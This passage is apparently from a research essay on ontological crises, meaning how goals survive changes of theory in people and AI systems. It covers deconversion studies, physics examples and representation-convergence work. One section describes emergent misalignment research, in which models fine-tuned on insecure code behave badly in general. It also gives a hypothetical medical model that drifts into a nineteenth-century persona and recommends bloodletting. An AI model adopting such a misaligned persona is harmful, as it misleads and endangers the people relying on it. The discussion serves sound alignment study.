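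This is the clearest support for a repertoire among these experiments, since changing the weights left the ontologies as they were. Both frameworks also had to be in the model before the training. De Bernardis trained a much smaller network from scratch on text without modern astronomy, then fine-tuned it on the same old books. Its statements became more ambiguous rather than more geocentric, and most were only partly coherent. In the larger model, framework and position may be less separate than measured, because the judge recognised frameworks largely by their vocabulary. All the prompts were in an old-fashioned style, which probably made premodern answers more common before and after the training.

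A model that has learned to imitate medieval astronomers would produce the same figures. Stronger evidence for imitation comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, starts to behave badly in general. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues that is the hardest to explain in any other way. When they presented the same insecure code as material for a computer security course, most of the general bad behaviour disappeared. The code was identical, but a different sort of person would have written it. The 2026 study also examined a model before any such training and found a small set of internal directions that bad behaviour in four unrelated subjects had in common. The training apparently strengthened a character that the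 model could already play.

How far a change spreads may also depend on the speaker the model imitates. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) relates the spread to the persona that the training context brings out and how it compares with the model's default persona. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that, after fine-tuning, how often a persona appears in one subject varies regularly with how often it appears in others, across several model families. Researchers could run the same kind of test on the bird names as on the insecure code, presenting the names as answers in a quiz about the history of ornithology. If the model had been imitating a nineteenth-century speaker, most of the effect on other subjects should disappear, because the writer of such a quiz would be modern.

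A change of speaker would not cause an ontological crisis in the strict sense, because the new speaker has goals that fit its ontology. The change can still be dangerous. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to recommend treatments and fine-tunes it on old medical books so that it can read the hospital's archive. If the model began to answer as a nineteenth-century doctor, its goal of curing patients would still be well defined, but it might recommend bloodletting.

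## Whether the things people value survive a change of theory

An agent with only one ontology might still keep its goals through a change of theory, because the old objects are usually still there under a new description. Atomic theory explained what water is and why it flows, but there is still water in the world, so someone who wanted a hot bath in 1700 could want the same thing today. If most discoveries are like this, crises would be rare even for agents without multiple ontologies. This explanation depends on whether new theories really do contain the old objects, and philosophers of physics have studied what that involves.

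### Recovering a fluid from atoms

Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box a few centimetres across that contains a fluid, such as water or chlorine gas. In the atomic description, the box holds nothing but atoms, about 10²⁴ of them, each with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity. Newton's laws and the forces between atoms determine how these numbers change. In the fluid description, the box holds no atoms, just a continuous substance whose density, pressure and temperature vary from place to place, and the equations of fluid dynamics determine how it moves.

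Physicists can get from a description of a gas as atoms to a description of it as a fluid by dividing it into small cells and averaging over the atoms in each. The density in a cell is the total mass of its atoms divided by the cell's volume. The atoms' average velocity is the flow, and the spread of their velocities around that average gives the temperature. Collisions soon bring each cell to a state that these averages describe well, and the conservation of mass, momentum and energy then determines how the averages change.

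This works only if the cells are large enough for density to be a precise quantity. A cube of air a hundredth of a millimetre across contains about 25 billion molecules, and that number typically varies by only about six parts in a million. A cube ten nanometres across contains about 25 molecules, and the number typically varies by five, or 20%.

Someone who wants the gas to be at 20 °C can use the same averages, which assign a temperature to almost any arrangement of atoms she is likely to meet. They amount to a translation map, which physicists worked out without anyone's goals in mind.

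Wallace also asks whether the fluid really exists. He rejects the answer that the two theories have separate domains, because physicists have derived much of fluid dynamics from the physics of atoms. He also rejects the answer that only atoms exist and the fluid is a convenient fiction. Atoms depend on subatomic particles, which depend on quantum fields, and today's theory of those fields probably approximates something deeper. By that reasoning, nothing scientists have described would exist, including people.

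Even if a fluid is just all its atoms taken together, some higher-level objects cannot be identified with a particular set of parts. A wave, for example, travels on while the water molecules it passes through stay roughly where they were. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Wallace treats higher-level objects as patterns in lower-level ones, and counts a pattern as real if theories that include it explain and predict things well.

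That standard preserves whatever is useful for prediction, but people sometimes value other things. The woman who would not exchange her great-grandfather's letter for a perfect forgery cares about a difference that is almost useless for predicting how the paper will behave. Physics can express the difference as a fact about where the paper has been, but a theory could be excellent by Wallace's standard and have no concept of a genuine letter.

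Wallace's account also gives less support to a single ontology than it first appears to. He thinks ontology depends on scale, so physicists talk about fluids at large scales and atoms at small ones, and seldom about both at once. Mathematics connects the scales, but the same mathematics often permits several ontologies. Fluid dynamics, for example, works equally well whether we treat density as basic and derive mass from it, or treat mass as basic and derive density. Wallace recommends using whichever ontology suits the task. An agent that followed his advice would have one connected body of mathematics and several ontologies for talking about it.

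### Limits and boundaries

Physicists often describe an old theory as a limit of the new one. For example, relativity becomes Newton's physics as the speed of light goes to infinity. Some of these limits are singular, meaning that behavior at the limit differs in kind from behavior anywhere near it.

Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so if you snap your fingers, nothing that happens there less than 1.3 seconds before or after the snap can affect it or be affected by it. Observers who move differently disagree about which moment in that 2.6-second interval is simultaneous with the snap, and relativity gives no reason to prefer one observer's answer. If light were ten times faster, the interval would shrink to 0.26 seconds but would still contain no special moment. Absolute simultaneity therefore does not emerge gradually as light gets faster. It would exist only if light were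 infinitely fast, because the interval would then be a single moment that every observer had to accept.

The bright lines of sunlight on the floor of a swimming pool are another example. The lines should be infinitely bright if light consists of rays, but have a finite brightness and fine fringes if it consists of waves. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining such borderline cases often takes ideas that neither theory supplies by itself.

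These examples are good evidence against the view that old theories are always exact special cases of new ones, but they are less of a threat to goals. Swimmers who enjoy the lines of light lost nothing when physicists replaced rays with waves. A singular limit endangers a goal only if the goal depends on something that exists only at the limit, such as a present moment that is the same for everyone.

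In *Segmenting Ontology*, Elder-Vass argues on different grounds that claims about what exists hold only within limits. He objects to writers who conclude from quantum mechanics that there are ultimately no individual things and then apply this conclusion to tables and people. He argues that scientists have always found something beneath the theories they took to be fundamental, so an ontology drawn from today's deepest theory is as provisional as any other.

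He proposes three segments with different but consistent ontologies. In the material segment, what a thing can do depends on how its parts are arranged in space, as with the cogs of a watch. In the social segment, it depends partly on what people believe. A president has her powers because other people think she has them, regardless of where she is. A person can also belong to a family, a political party and a rock band at the same time, unlike a wheel, which can belong to only one bicycle. In the quantum segment, particles may have no definite position until they interact with larger systems.

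Elder-Vass thinks such interactions connect the quantum segment to the material one by giving the parts of ordinary objects definite positions relative to one another. He accepts that nobody yet understands the mechanism, but he argues that physicists could revise the lowest segment without changing the higher ones. If so, most of what people value would survive discoveries in fundamental physics.

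Social things face a different danger, because a change in what people believe can destroy them. If everyone stopped believing that a country's banknotes were worth anything, they would be worth nothing. A woman who kept her savings in those banknotes would be poor, though her goal would still be well defined.

### Water, phlogiston and the present moment

Even objects that survive a change of theory can be hard to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) describes tables as at least as puzzling as numbers, and warns that some solutions imply there are too many tables. If you removed one atom from a table, what remained would still be a table. That slightly smaller collection of atoms was there all along, so perhaps it was already a second table, and there was another for every atom you might have removed. Someone who wants a table to eat at can ignore this,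 but a machine built to maximise the number of tables could not, because the most generous way of counting would give it an astronomical score for a single table.

Phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly release, did not survive the change to a newer chemistry. Burning 24 grams of magnesium leaves 40 grams of ash, because the metal combines with 16 grams of oxygen. If burning only released phlogiston, the phlogiston would have to weigh minus 16 grams. Nothing in the newer chemistry behaves as phlogiston was supposed to, so a chemist who wanted a jar of pure phlogiston had nothing to pursue instead. But some goals that mentioned phlogiston still made sense. A smith who wanted to keep the phlogiston in his iron, so that the iron would not rust, could keep oxygen away from it instead.

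Absolute simultaneity survives only as an approximation. Two people who pass each other at speed v disagree about what is happening "now" at a distance d by about

vd / c²

where c is the speed of light. An airline passenger travelling at 250 metres per second and a friend on the ground below disagree by at most 35 billionths of a second about what is happening now on the other side of the Earth. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, walking towards it at one metre per second changes the answer by three days. "Everyone alive now" is therefore precise enough for any purpose on Earth, but not for someone who cares about people in other galaxies.

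### Souls and ancestors

Suppose an eighteenth-century altruist is deciding whether to eat meat, and he asks a visitor from the present whether animals have souls. She could explain that souls are not what matters and introduce him to modern theories of moral status, but he would probably walk away. If he cares about souls because he thinks only beings with souls can suffer, she could instead answer whether animals can suffer. The helpful answer is then "yes", even though she doesn't believe in souls.

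The question is hard to answer because a soul was supposed to be what suffers, what reasons about right and wrong, and what survives death. The visitor thinks pigs have only the first capacity, so her answer depends on which one he cares about, and he may never have had to choose. Her own concepts may not be much better. If he asked what suffering was, she might call it a kind of subjective experience and then be unable to say what that was.

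An optimist could reply that science has fewer large mistakes left to correct than it had in the eighteenth century. Major changes of theory seem to have become rarer over the last hundred years, even though there are far more scientists. But many physicists felt similarly secure at the end of the nineteenth century, shortly before relativity and quantum mechanics. Successful prediction is also weak evidence about what exists when rival ontologies predict the same things. The optimist's argument is weakest for consciousness and ethics, where there are few successful predictions.

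The altruist had only one question to translate. Someone else might justify almost everything she values by whether it makes her dead ancestors happy, because she believes they can still be happy or sad. She keeps honest accounts, tends the family graves and refuses to speak to a neighbour whose family once quarrelled with hers. She also likes music, which has nothing to do with her ancestors. Then she comes to believe that the dead feel nothing.

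She might respond in any of four ways. She could give up everything she had justified by her ancestors' happiness, which would leave only the music. She could go on valuing all the same things for their own sake. She could keep them all by adopting a more abstract idea of making her ancestors happy, such as doing what they would have wanted. Or she could keep most of them but reconsider those where ancestor worship had distorted her judgement, perhaps staying honest but ending the feud.

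The differences would show up in what she did later. Suppose she found a diary in which her great-grandfather regretted the quarrel. If she was doing what her ancestors would have wanted, she would visit the neighbour. If she had come to value the feud for its own sake, the diary would not change what she did.

The right response depends partly on whether her ancestors' happiness was really her goal or only the reason she gave for things she would have valued anyway. She may not know which it was, and she couldn't determine the right response by learning more facts about the dead. The idea that new theories contain the old objects as patterns doesn't help her either, because nothing in the world ever had the pattern of a contented ancestor watching over the farm.

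She was wrong about happy ancestors at the level of everyday life, not of physics. Tables don't appear on a list of particles, but a person can want more of them without settling whether they are fundamental. Her difficulty is therefore different from the worry some people have that hardly anything we value is real if only the most basic things are real.

### A goal that depends on the present moment

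In *Ontological Crises* (2018), on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey describes a case he does not know how he would want to resolve. A programmer who thinks in terms of Newton's physics builds a powerful AI system on the principle that only people who exist now matter morally. The system accepts changes to its ethics only from him, and he dies. Later, people from Earth settle in distant galaxies, and the system has to apply the principle to them using relativity.

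Its most obvious option is to use "now" as its own motion defines it. The Earth goes round the Sun at 30 kilometres per second. For a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away, this can move "now" forward by as much as 250 years and, six months later, back by as much again. The Earth's rotation adds a daily swing of up to four years in each direction, so a settler born at the wrong time could begin and cease to matter every day. McCluskey thinks the system would choose this rule if it simply looked for the closest match to the programmer's criterion. He lists five alternatives:

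| Whom the system could count | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| People born before "now" in some standard frame of reference | The choice of frame looks arbitrary |
| People whose birth it could in principle have observed by now | The programmer probably did not think that people become real when they become observable |
| People whose birth it can no longer affect | This may include astronomical numbers of distant descendants |
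| Everyone, whenever they are born | It abandons the programmer's principle |
| Whomever the programmer would have counted if he had given up the principle | He is no longer there to correct a wrong guess |

In the same galaxy, the system could have observed only births that happened at least 2.5 million years ago, and it can no longer affect any that will happen in the next 2.5 million years. The second and third rules in the table therefore disagree about everyone born there in that five-million-year period.

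A defender of the standard frame could point out that cosmologists already have one, in which the radiation left over from the early universe looks almost the same in every direction. Using it would stop the daily swings, but it would not explain why being born before a particular cosmic date should matter morally. That seemed to need no explanation when people assumed there was only one present moment.

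McCluskey says he can still switch back to thinking in Newton's terms, and that the distinction between people who exist and people who don't then seems reasonable again. This sounds like a repertoire of ontologies. Most people who hold this principle could safely rely on such a repertoire, since their decisions concern people on Earth. But the AI system needs a policy for distant galaxies, where the Newtonian idea of "now" fails.

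### Concepts that different minds might share

Even if an object survives in a new theory, an AI system that uses the theory might have no concept of it. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, makes this less likely than it sounds. In the statement quoted in *Natural Abstraction*, he proposes that for most systems, the information about the system that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself. He also proposes that these simple summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones.

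A gas is the best case for the hypothesis. Molecular collisions quickly scramble the details of its starting state, and after that little besides its energy, volume and number of molecules is useful for prediction. Any mind that cannot track every molecule has good reason to use these quantities, however intelligent it is.

*Three Kinds of Ontological Foundations* addresses the related question of why a water bottle seems like a thing while its left half does not. A plausible answer is that the two halves move together, so anyone who tracks the left half also learns where the right half is and has little reason to treat the left half as a separate object.

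Wentworth and Lorell offer two pieces of evidence that minds share concepts. People understand one another's words, and neural networks appear to contain representations of many human concepts. But people have similar brains and bodies, and most of these networks learned from text and photographs that people made. The agreement may reflect what people choose to describe and photograph as much as how the world is divided up. *Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis. Which concepts are useful for prediction also depends on what a mind needs to predict, so a dog might reasonably sort bottles by what they last held.

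In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea about neural networks, called the Platonic representation hypothesis. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises it as the claim that increasingly capable models approach a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design, training data, or whether they process images or text.

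To test this, researchers can give 1,000 photographs to one network and their captions to another. For a given photograph, they can then find the ten others with the closest representations, and the ten captions whose representations are closest to that of its own caption. By chance, only about 0.1 of those ten captions would belong to one of the ten photographs, on average. If three do, the networks represent similarity in partly the same way. The hypothesis predicts that this overlap grows as networks improve.

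However, larger networks can also score higher without being more alike. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and keep the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a lucky match, and two with 48 layers give 2,304. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for such effects by shuffling the data to find the scores that unrelated representations would get. After the correction, measures that compare the overall arrangement of items showed little convergence. The networks still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

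Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the overall convergence because it was applied to the best match across layers, but they regard the question as open. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that representations converge overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, that models may come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their observations. This fits the networks that learned either ellipses or forces from the same planetary orbits, depending on how many past positions they could see. What a model learns depends on which observations it has, as well as on the world that generates them.

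A goal may also fail to carry over from one network to another even when both represent the same things as similar. Both could place carbon-14 diamonds next to ordinary ones, for example, while only one classifies them as diamonds.

### Whether a better predictor would need different concepts

Human concepts contain some error, and a very capable AI system would aim for much less, which it could perhaps achieve only with an ontology very different from ours. Some people who reject the natural abstraction hypothesis for this reason expect powerful AI systems to have concepts similar to one another's but not to ours.

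Such a system could still understand people. A four-year-old may think that governments do bad things because they contain Evil people, and that the solution is to replace them with Good people. An adult can follow this reasoning and predict what the child will say next, but would not use it to reform a government. In the same way, a system might understand exactly what we mean by "soul" or "happiness", just as a language model can explain what people mean by "vampire", but not use these ideas when it plans.

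Wallace offers a partial answer, taken from Dennett. Suppose alien scientists could predict everything a person did by following each of her atoms. They would still be missing something if they didn't know they could predict her actions much more simply from her beliefs and desires. Large-scale patterns still exist when someone has a more detailed theory, and no realistic system could do without them. But this shows only that a better predictor would use some large-scale concepts, and it might find better ones than ours.

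Medicine has changed its concepts in this way. Doctors in 1750 diagnosed dropsy, a swelling caused by fluid. Doctors now treat the swelling as a sign of heart failure, kidney disease or several other conditions, which need different treatments. A patient from 1750 who wanted the swelling in her legs to go down could easily explain this to a modern doctor, but if she asked for the best drug for dropsy, he would first have to find out what was causing it.

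## How rare ontological crises are, and which explanations fit

How rare ontological crises are depends on which of the three conditions we count. Distress is fairly common, at least among people who give up a religion. Conflicts between translation maps are also common but easy to overlook. Clear cases of a goal that has become undefined are hard to find. If a patient's "dropsy" could be any of several diseases, her goal no longer picks out one treatment, but neither she nor her doctor would call this a crisis.

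### Goals that stop making sense

Nearly everyone who goes to school learns that ordinary things are made of atoms. In an online discussion of whether people have ontological crises, one participant said that knowing this had never made it hard to eat an apple. Losing belief in God should be a harder test, because a former believer thinks that nothing in the world matches the old description of God, whereas atoms give a better description of the apple.

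Suppose a believer always puts pleasing God first and uses her other goals only to break ties. If she becomes certain that there is no God, only those other goals are left to guide her, and her life may change completely. But if she thinks there is even a one-in-a-million chance that God exists, pleasing him still comes first and she will go on behaving as before.

Few people fit either description. Believers often break commandments that they accept, so pleasing God must be one consideration among several. A believer might give pleasing God a weight of 5, her family 3 and her friends 2. If she loses her faith, the 5 disappears, but her other goals are still defined and her family still outweighs her friends by 3 to 2.

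This conclusion rests on argument rather than a count of cases. Surveys of former believers would probably miss an undefined goal, because they measure values such as security, achievement and benevolence, which make sense with or without God. Whether someone still knows what it would mean to do God's will isn't covered.

Infants may go through a deeper change in ontology than any adult does. Psychologists once thought babies had to learn that a spoon still exists when it is behind a cup, but later experiments found signs of this knowledge very early. If babies do learn it, they acquire an ontology of lasting objects within months and want milk throughout, though nobody can ask them what the change was like.

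### Conflicts that people overlook

The writer who imagined the coin-collecting robot thinks that people already face ontological crises over pain and selfishness, but seldom notice because daily life rarely forces them to resolve these crises. When a sceptic in the discussion asked for a real example, the writer offered the question of when a fetus, or an animal, can feel pain that matters morally. The sceptic saw no crisis there, replying that a fetus matters more as it develops and that he was comfortable eating meat. Another participant asked at what stage of development the suffering of 100 fetuses would equal that of one newborn, and the sceptic questioned whether anyone had ever needed to know.

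Anyone who buys meat could use an estimate of how much a chicken's suffering counts relative to a cow's. One cow provides roughly as much meat as 150 chickens. If a chicken's suffering counts for a tenth as much as a cow's, the chickens' suffering adds up to that of 15 cows, so beef is the kinder choice. If it counts for a thousandth as much, the total is 0.15 of a cow, and chicken is kinder. Both figures fit the view that suffering matters by degrees. For a shopper who holds that view and cares about animals, the right choice depends on a figure that her view doesn't specify, and she may never realize this.

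This is less clearly an *ontological* crisis. Neuroscience has provided new ways to compare a chicken with a cow, such as counting neurons, but people disagreed about animals' pain long before anyone had heard of neurons. If the goal was always ambiguous, a change of ontology did not cause the ambiguity. So conflicts between maps are common, but it is hard to say how many of them new theories caused.

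Free will is a better candidate for an ontological crisis, because the conflict between free will and physical explanation grew sharper as scientists explained more of what people do. Some people deny that humans are wholly physical, others redefine free will so that a physical being can have it, and others conclude that nobody has it. Someone who thinks that only free people deserve punishment will treat prisoners differently depending on which response she chooses. But most people never choose, and they go on blaming one another.

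### Distress after losing a belief

The same online discussion includes accounts of distress. One participant stopped believing that the universe has a meaning and was depressed for about two weeks, surprised that something that seemed trivial could matter so much. The depression lifted with the thought that being built to care about things is reason enough to care, and the participant now prefers the new outlook. Another reached a similar view through the philosopher Max Stirner without becoming unhappy first. These stories show that such distress happens, but not how often. People who never recovered may also be less likely to write about it, so the stories could make recovery look more common than it is.

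*What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (Jarrett, 2018) describes a larger study, in which Harry Hui and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong gave Chinese Protestants the same questionnaires six times in three years. Over 600 people completed them all, and 188 of them stopped calling themselves Christian, most becoming non-believers. Compared with those who stayed, about half of those who left became less depressed and anxious, and about half became more so. Extraverts with adequate psychological resources tended to do well, while people who had been neurotic or in poor health beforehand tended to do badly.

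A Dutch survey seems to show less disturbance. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used 11 rounds of data from about 20,000 adults, 450 of whom left Christianity. The leavers became slightly less agreeable, conscientious and open when they left, but their average well-being did not change. However, an average can hide the pattern that Hui's team found. If half the leavers gained half a point of well-being and the other half lost half a point, the average change would be zero.

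The Dutch leavers' religious beliefs and practices declined before, during and after their departure. This fits a gradual change in the weights on two ontologies better than a sudden replacement of one by the other, although some people may have lost their belief abruptly, years before or after they left.

A survey of 36,908 American adults in 2023 and 2024 gives a rough upper limit on how common this kind of crisis is. Christian Today's *New study uncovers why some people leave their childhood faith* reports that 56% still had the religion they grew up in and another 9% had grown up without one and still had none, so about 35% had changed. Even if all of those who changed had lost their belief in God, and half had become more distressed, as in Hong Kong, only about 17% of adults would have had such a crisis.

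The true figure is probably much lower. Some of the 35% moved from one faith to another, and Pew Research Center (2024) found that most Americans with no religious affiliation still believe in God or another higher power. Leaving a church can also mean losing friends and quarrelling with parents, which would upset someone even if their goals were still well defined. To separate these causes, researchers could compare people who have stopped believing but still attend services with people who still believe but have stopped attending. If a change of ontology causes the distress, the first group should be more distressed.

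### What former believers keep

People who leave a religion seem to keep many of its values. *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020) describes research by Daryl Van Tongeren and colleagues in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. In one study, 1,626 people could donate part of their payment to Save the Children. Current believers gave the most, former believers less, and people who had never been religious the least.

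The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values* reports the same three steps for the values of security, conformity and tradition among young Americans whom researchers followed for ten or eleven years. The pattern was clearest among former evangelical Protestants. It weakened over time, as former believers came to resemble people who had never been religious.

It is hard to tell how much anyone's values changed. In Hong Kong, people who later left Christianity already cared less about conformity, tradition and benevolence than other Christians did before leaving. Suppose most believers score 5 on tradition and lifelong non-believers score 3. A believer who scores 4 and then leaves will fall between the two groups even if her values haven't changed.

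Some values do seem to shift when people leave religion. Gayman (2021), in *'Residue effect'*, reports that former believers valued self-direction, pleasure and achievement more than people who had never been religious, perhaps because they were enjoying new freedoms. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) found, across eight samples and 11,017 people, that leaving predicted a move towards liberal politics. PsyPost reports that in one of these samples, former believers' politics did not differ significantly from those of people who had never been religious, and there was no sign that their old views had faded slowly.

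Chen and Streib, in *Characteristics, predictors and outcomes of religious deconversion*, also found that the signs of lasting religious influence seemed to fade as religion became irrelevant to people who had left it. They had data on 502 Germans and Americans from about eight years before and eight years after they reported whether they had left their childhood religion.

Fragments of the old ontology can last too. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) surveyed 925 people and found that former believers kept more belief in hell and the devil than people who had never been religious. This was true even of some who no longer believed in God. In Christian teaching, hell depends on a God who judges people, so someone who believes in hell but not God has kept a piece of the religious ontology, much as diSessa would expect, rather than a complete one to use on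 suitable occasions.

### Monks who deny the self and fear losing it

Wanting to go on living seems to require a self that could still exist tomorrow. Buddhist philosophers deny that such a self exists and argue that people who understand this have no reason to fear its destruction. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested whether the teaching reduces that fear. They gave questionnaires to Tibetan monastics living in India, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Americans, and asked 30 Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer. In the table, higher scores on the two seven-point scales mean stronger belief or greater fear.

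| Group | Belief in a lasting core self (1–7) | Cope with death by thinking that no self lasts | Fear of the self's destruction (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 |
| Lay Tibetans | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 |
| Bhutanese | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 |
| Hindus | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 |
| Christian Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 |
| Nonreligious Americans | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 |
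| Scholars' ideal | 1.53 | 90% | 2.23 |

The monastics rejected the self almost as firmly as the scholars thought they should, but they feared its destruction far more than any other group did. Their total scores on the questionnaire were similar to those of most other groups, so they were not more afraid of death in every respect.

In a second task, people imagined that they had six months to live and one dose of a medicine that would give them six months more. They could give the dose to a stranger instead, and the researchers varied how much longer the stranger would live, from a month to more than five years. Of the monastics, 72% would never give up the dose, compared with 34% of the Hindus, 31% of the nonreligious Americans and 26% of the Christians.

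The monastics may have read the fear scale backwards. On the original form, 1 meant "totally correct" and 7 "totally incorrect", the reverse of the questions about a core self, and the researchers flipped the answers afterwards. If the monastics misread the scale, their true score would be 8 − 5.74 = 2.26, almost exactly the scholars' ideal. But they also showed unusual concern for their own survival in the medicine task, which used a different format, so a misreading is unlikely to explain both results.

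Nichols and colleagues think the monastics keep a strong sense of being the same person over time, because they remember past experiences and imagine future ones as their own. The doctrine may persuade them only that nothing of the self passes from one life to the next. Death would then end the only self they feel they have. But nonreligious Americans also feel that they last through life, and they had the weakest belief in an afterlife of any group, and their fear score was only 3.33. So this may explain why the doctrine fails to reduce fear, but not why the monastics fear death more than the other groups do.

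The monastics' wish to live may still have been well defined. Many Buddhists deny only an unchanging self, and accept that persons exist in a "conventional" sense, as changing collections of traits and events. This provides a translation map, since "I want to live" can mean wanting the collection to continue. The teaching was supposed to make the monastics care less about living, but on this evidence it did not.

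The study is limited because it compares groups at one time rather than following people as they learn the doctrine, and none of the participants were long-term meditators. It also concerns only one Tibetan tradition. Garfield, Nichols and colleagues warn in an earlier paper on the same research, *Ego, Egoism and the Impact of Religion on Ethical Experience* (2014), that Buddhists have defended an enormous variety of positions.

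### Five explanations compared

So most people can still make choices when their beliefs about what exists change. At least five explanations could account for this, and each makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Context keeps ontologies apart | Changing the setting changes what people value, back and forth, without new evidence |
| Values stay tied to the old ontology | People go on valuing something even while they have in mind a theory that leaves it out |
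| Values rest on feelings | Changing how something feels changes its value, even if beliefs about it stay the same |
| The old objects survive in the new theory | Trouble arises mainly over things for which the new theory has no place |
| Crises go unrecognised, or nothing has forced them yet | A choice that separates the possible meanings of a goal divides people who agree about the facts |

The explanation from context has the least support so far. Young points out that participants in the donation study first answered questions about religion, which may have reminded former believers of religious values. If so, the study accidentally shows context changing what people value. Van Tongeren thinks this is unlikely because the participants also answered many other questions. Researchers could settle the matter by randomly assigning half the participants to donate before answering any questions.

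The Tibetan monastics are evidence against it. Their questionnaire packets covered both the self and death, so the doctrine was presumably fresh in their minds, yet they still feared death. *Religiosity and Mental Health* also gives some reason to doubt that switching protects people. Non-believers who said their attitude might change in times of distress had worse mental health than those who expected to stay non-believers. But their worse mental health may have made them expect to turn to religion.

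By contrast, the monastics are the best evidence that values can stay tied to an old ontology. They deny that a lasting self exists and take comfort in that denial, yet they still dread losing the self. But this explanation predicts that they would be about as frightened as other people, and they were more frightened. It also has trouble accounting for former believers whose politics changed soon after they left, since some of their values evidently did follow the change of belief.

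The monastics' fear fits the explanation from feelings equally well, since a remembered childhood still feels like one's own, whatever one believes about selves. Buddhist philosophers distinguish a belief in the self learned from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate sense of self, which only prolonged meditation can remove. The explanation could be tested by comparing long-term meditators with monastics who hold the same doctrine but have meditated little. If fear of death depends on the innate sense of self, the long-term meditators should be less afraid. The closest support for the explanation so far is the experiment in which salt-deprived rats sought out a taste they had previously avoided.

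According to Baptist Standard's *New Pew study debunks myths about the nonreligious*, 83% of religiously unaffiliated Americans say the wish to avoid hurting people is key to how they tell right from wrong. This wish would survive a loss of faith if it rested on sympathy, or if it had always been a goal about ordinary people that had nothing to do with God.

The idea that objects survive a change in ontology explains why atoms are so much easier to accept than a meaningless universe. It also has some support from the lack of reports of people who stopped wanting water when they learned its chemical formula. But former believers who become atheists lose God from their ontology and still keep many of their values and, on average, much the same level of well-being. So people's goals can survive even when the object does not.

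People who reject a supernatural afterlife sometimes find a substitute for it. *A Sense of Continuity in Mortality?* examined what 387 science-oriented Finns thought remains after death. The largest group among those who commented on such beliefs, 22% of all respondents, stressed that they did not believe in any continuation. But one respondent wrote that the dead are present in the thoughts of the living, and considered this a valuable life after death. Someone who had hoped to see her mother again might not accept that as the same thing.

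The idea that ontological crises go unrecognised is hard to disprove, because any calm person could be having one without knowing it. Evidence for it would have to come from cases in which a new choice exposed the conflict, and the definition of death is one such case. Until the mid-twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity nearly always stopped within minutes of one another, so it hardly mattered which of them "alive" referred to. Then mechanical ventilators let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after her brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed counting such patients as dead, and many countries adopted similar rules. Some families still disagree, even when they accept everything the doctors tell them about the patient's brain.

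This case supports the prediction, though a machine rather than a new theory exposed the conflict. The ability to copy minds could expose a similar conflict in the concept of "the same person". But the explanation does not cover people who have already noticed that something they valued does not exist, such as former believers, who recognised the change and carried on.

The five explanations can each fit different cases. The explanation that objects survive seems to cover most discoveries in physics and chemistry, while the monastics' fear points to old ontologies or feelings. Unresolved questions about pain and death better fit the explanation that people can ignore a conflict until a choice depends on it.

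### Loose goals

The sixth explanation, mentioned earlier, is William Gillis's proposal in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that loose goals and a fragile sense of self help people survive crises. He says a few people break down, retreat into a cult or kill themselves when their worldview changes, but most "power through".

For example, suppose a man gives exactly a tenth of his income to his church because he thinks God requires it, while his sister gives because she wants to be generous. If both lose their faith, he no longer has a reason to give a tenth, or to give to the church. She can continue almost as before, but partly because her goal never specified whether she should give 2% or 20%.

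Gillis adds a mechanism in which different thoughts and desires are active at different times, so a person drinking coffee in the morning differs slightly from the same person walking home in the evening. Many versions of her therefore encounter a new theory. Some cope badly with it and others well, and their responses gradually merge. People also carry rough simulations of their friends and relatives, whose outlooks may influence their own. The sister might despair on Sunday morning, when she would have been in church, but happily plan a donation on Wednesday after lunch with an atheist friend.

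This resembles a repertoire of ontologies, but Gillis emphasizes mixing ontologies more than keeping them apart. The mixing changes people's values as well as their beliefs, so they may want different things after a crisis. The move towards liberal politics among former believers fits this, although a change of friends could also cause it. Gillis also suggests that people with a more precise idea of themselves, or less empathy, cope worse with new worldviews. That would be a useful test, but his only evidence is his own impression.

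Gillis infers that an AI system capable of pioneering science would also need to be open to changes in its values. On this view, a system devoted to making paperclips would either drift away from that goal or fail to understand the discoveries it needed to become dangerous. Gillis makes this inference conditional on there being no other way to survive an ontological crisis. But a system might instead translate its goal into the new ontology or keep it in the original one, so it would be risky to rely on such a system failing at science.

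### Whether people need many ontologies to avoid crises

Ontological crises can be rare even if agents don't hold a distribution over ontologies. A woman with a single everyday ontology can learn chemistry, or stop believing in God, and still have well-defined goals for her children, her garden and her health. She would adopt the new theory and go on living much as before, which is also what the repertoire view predicts.

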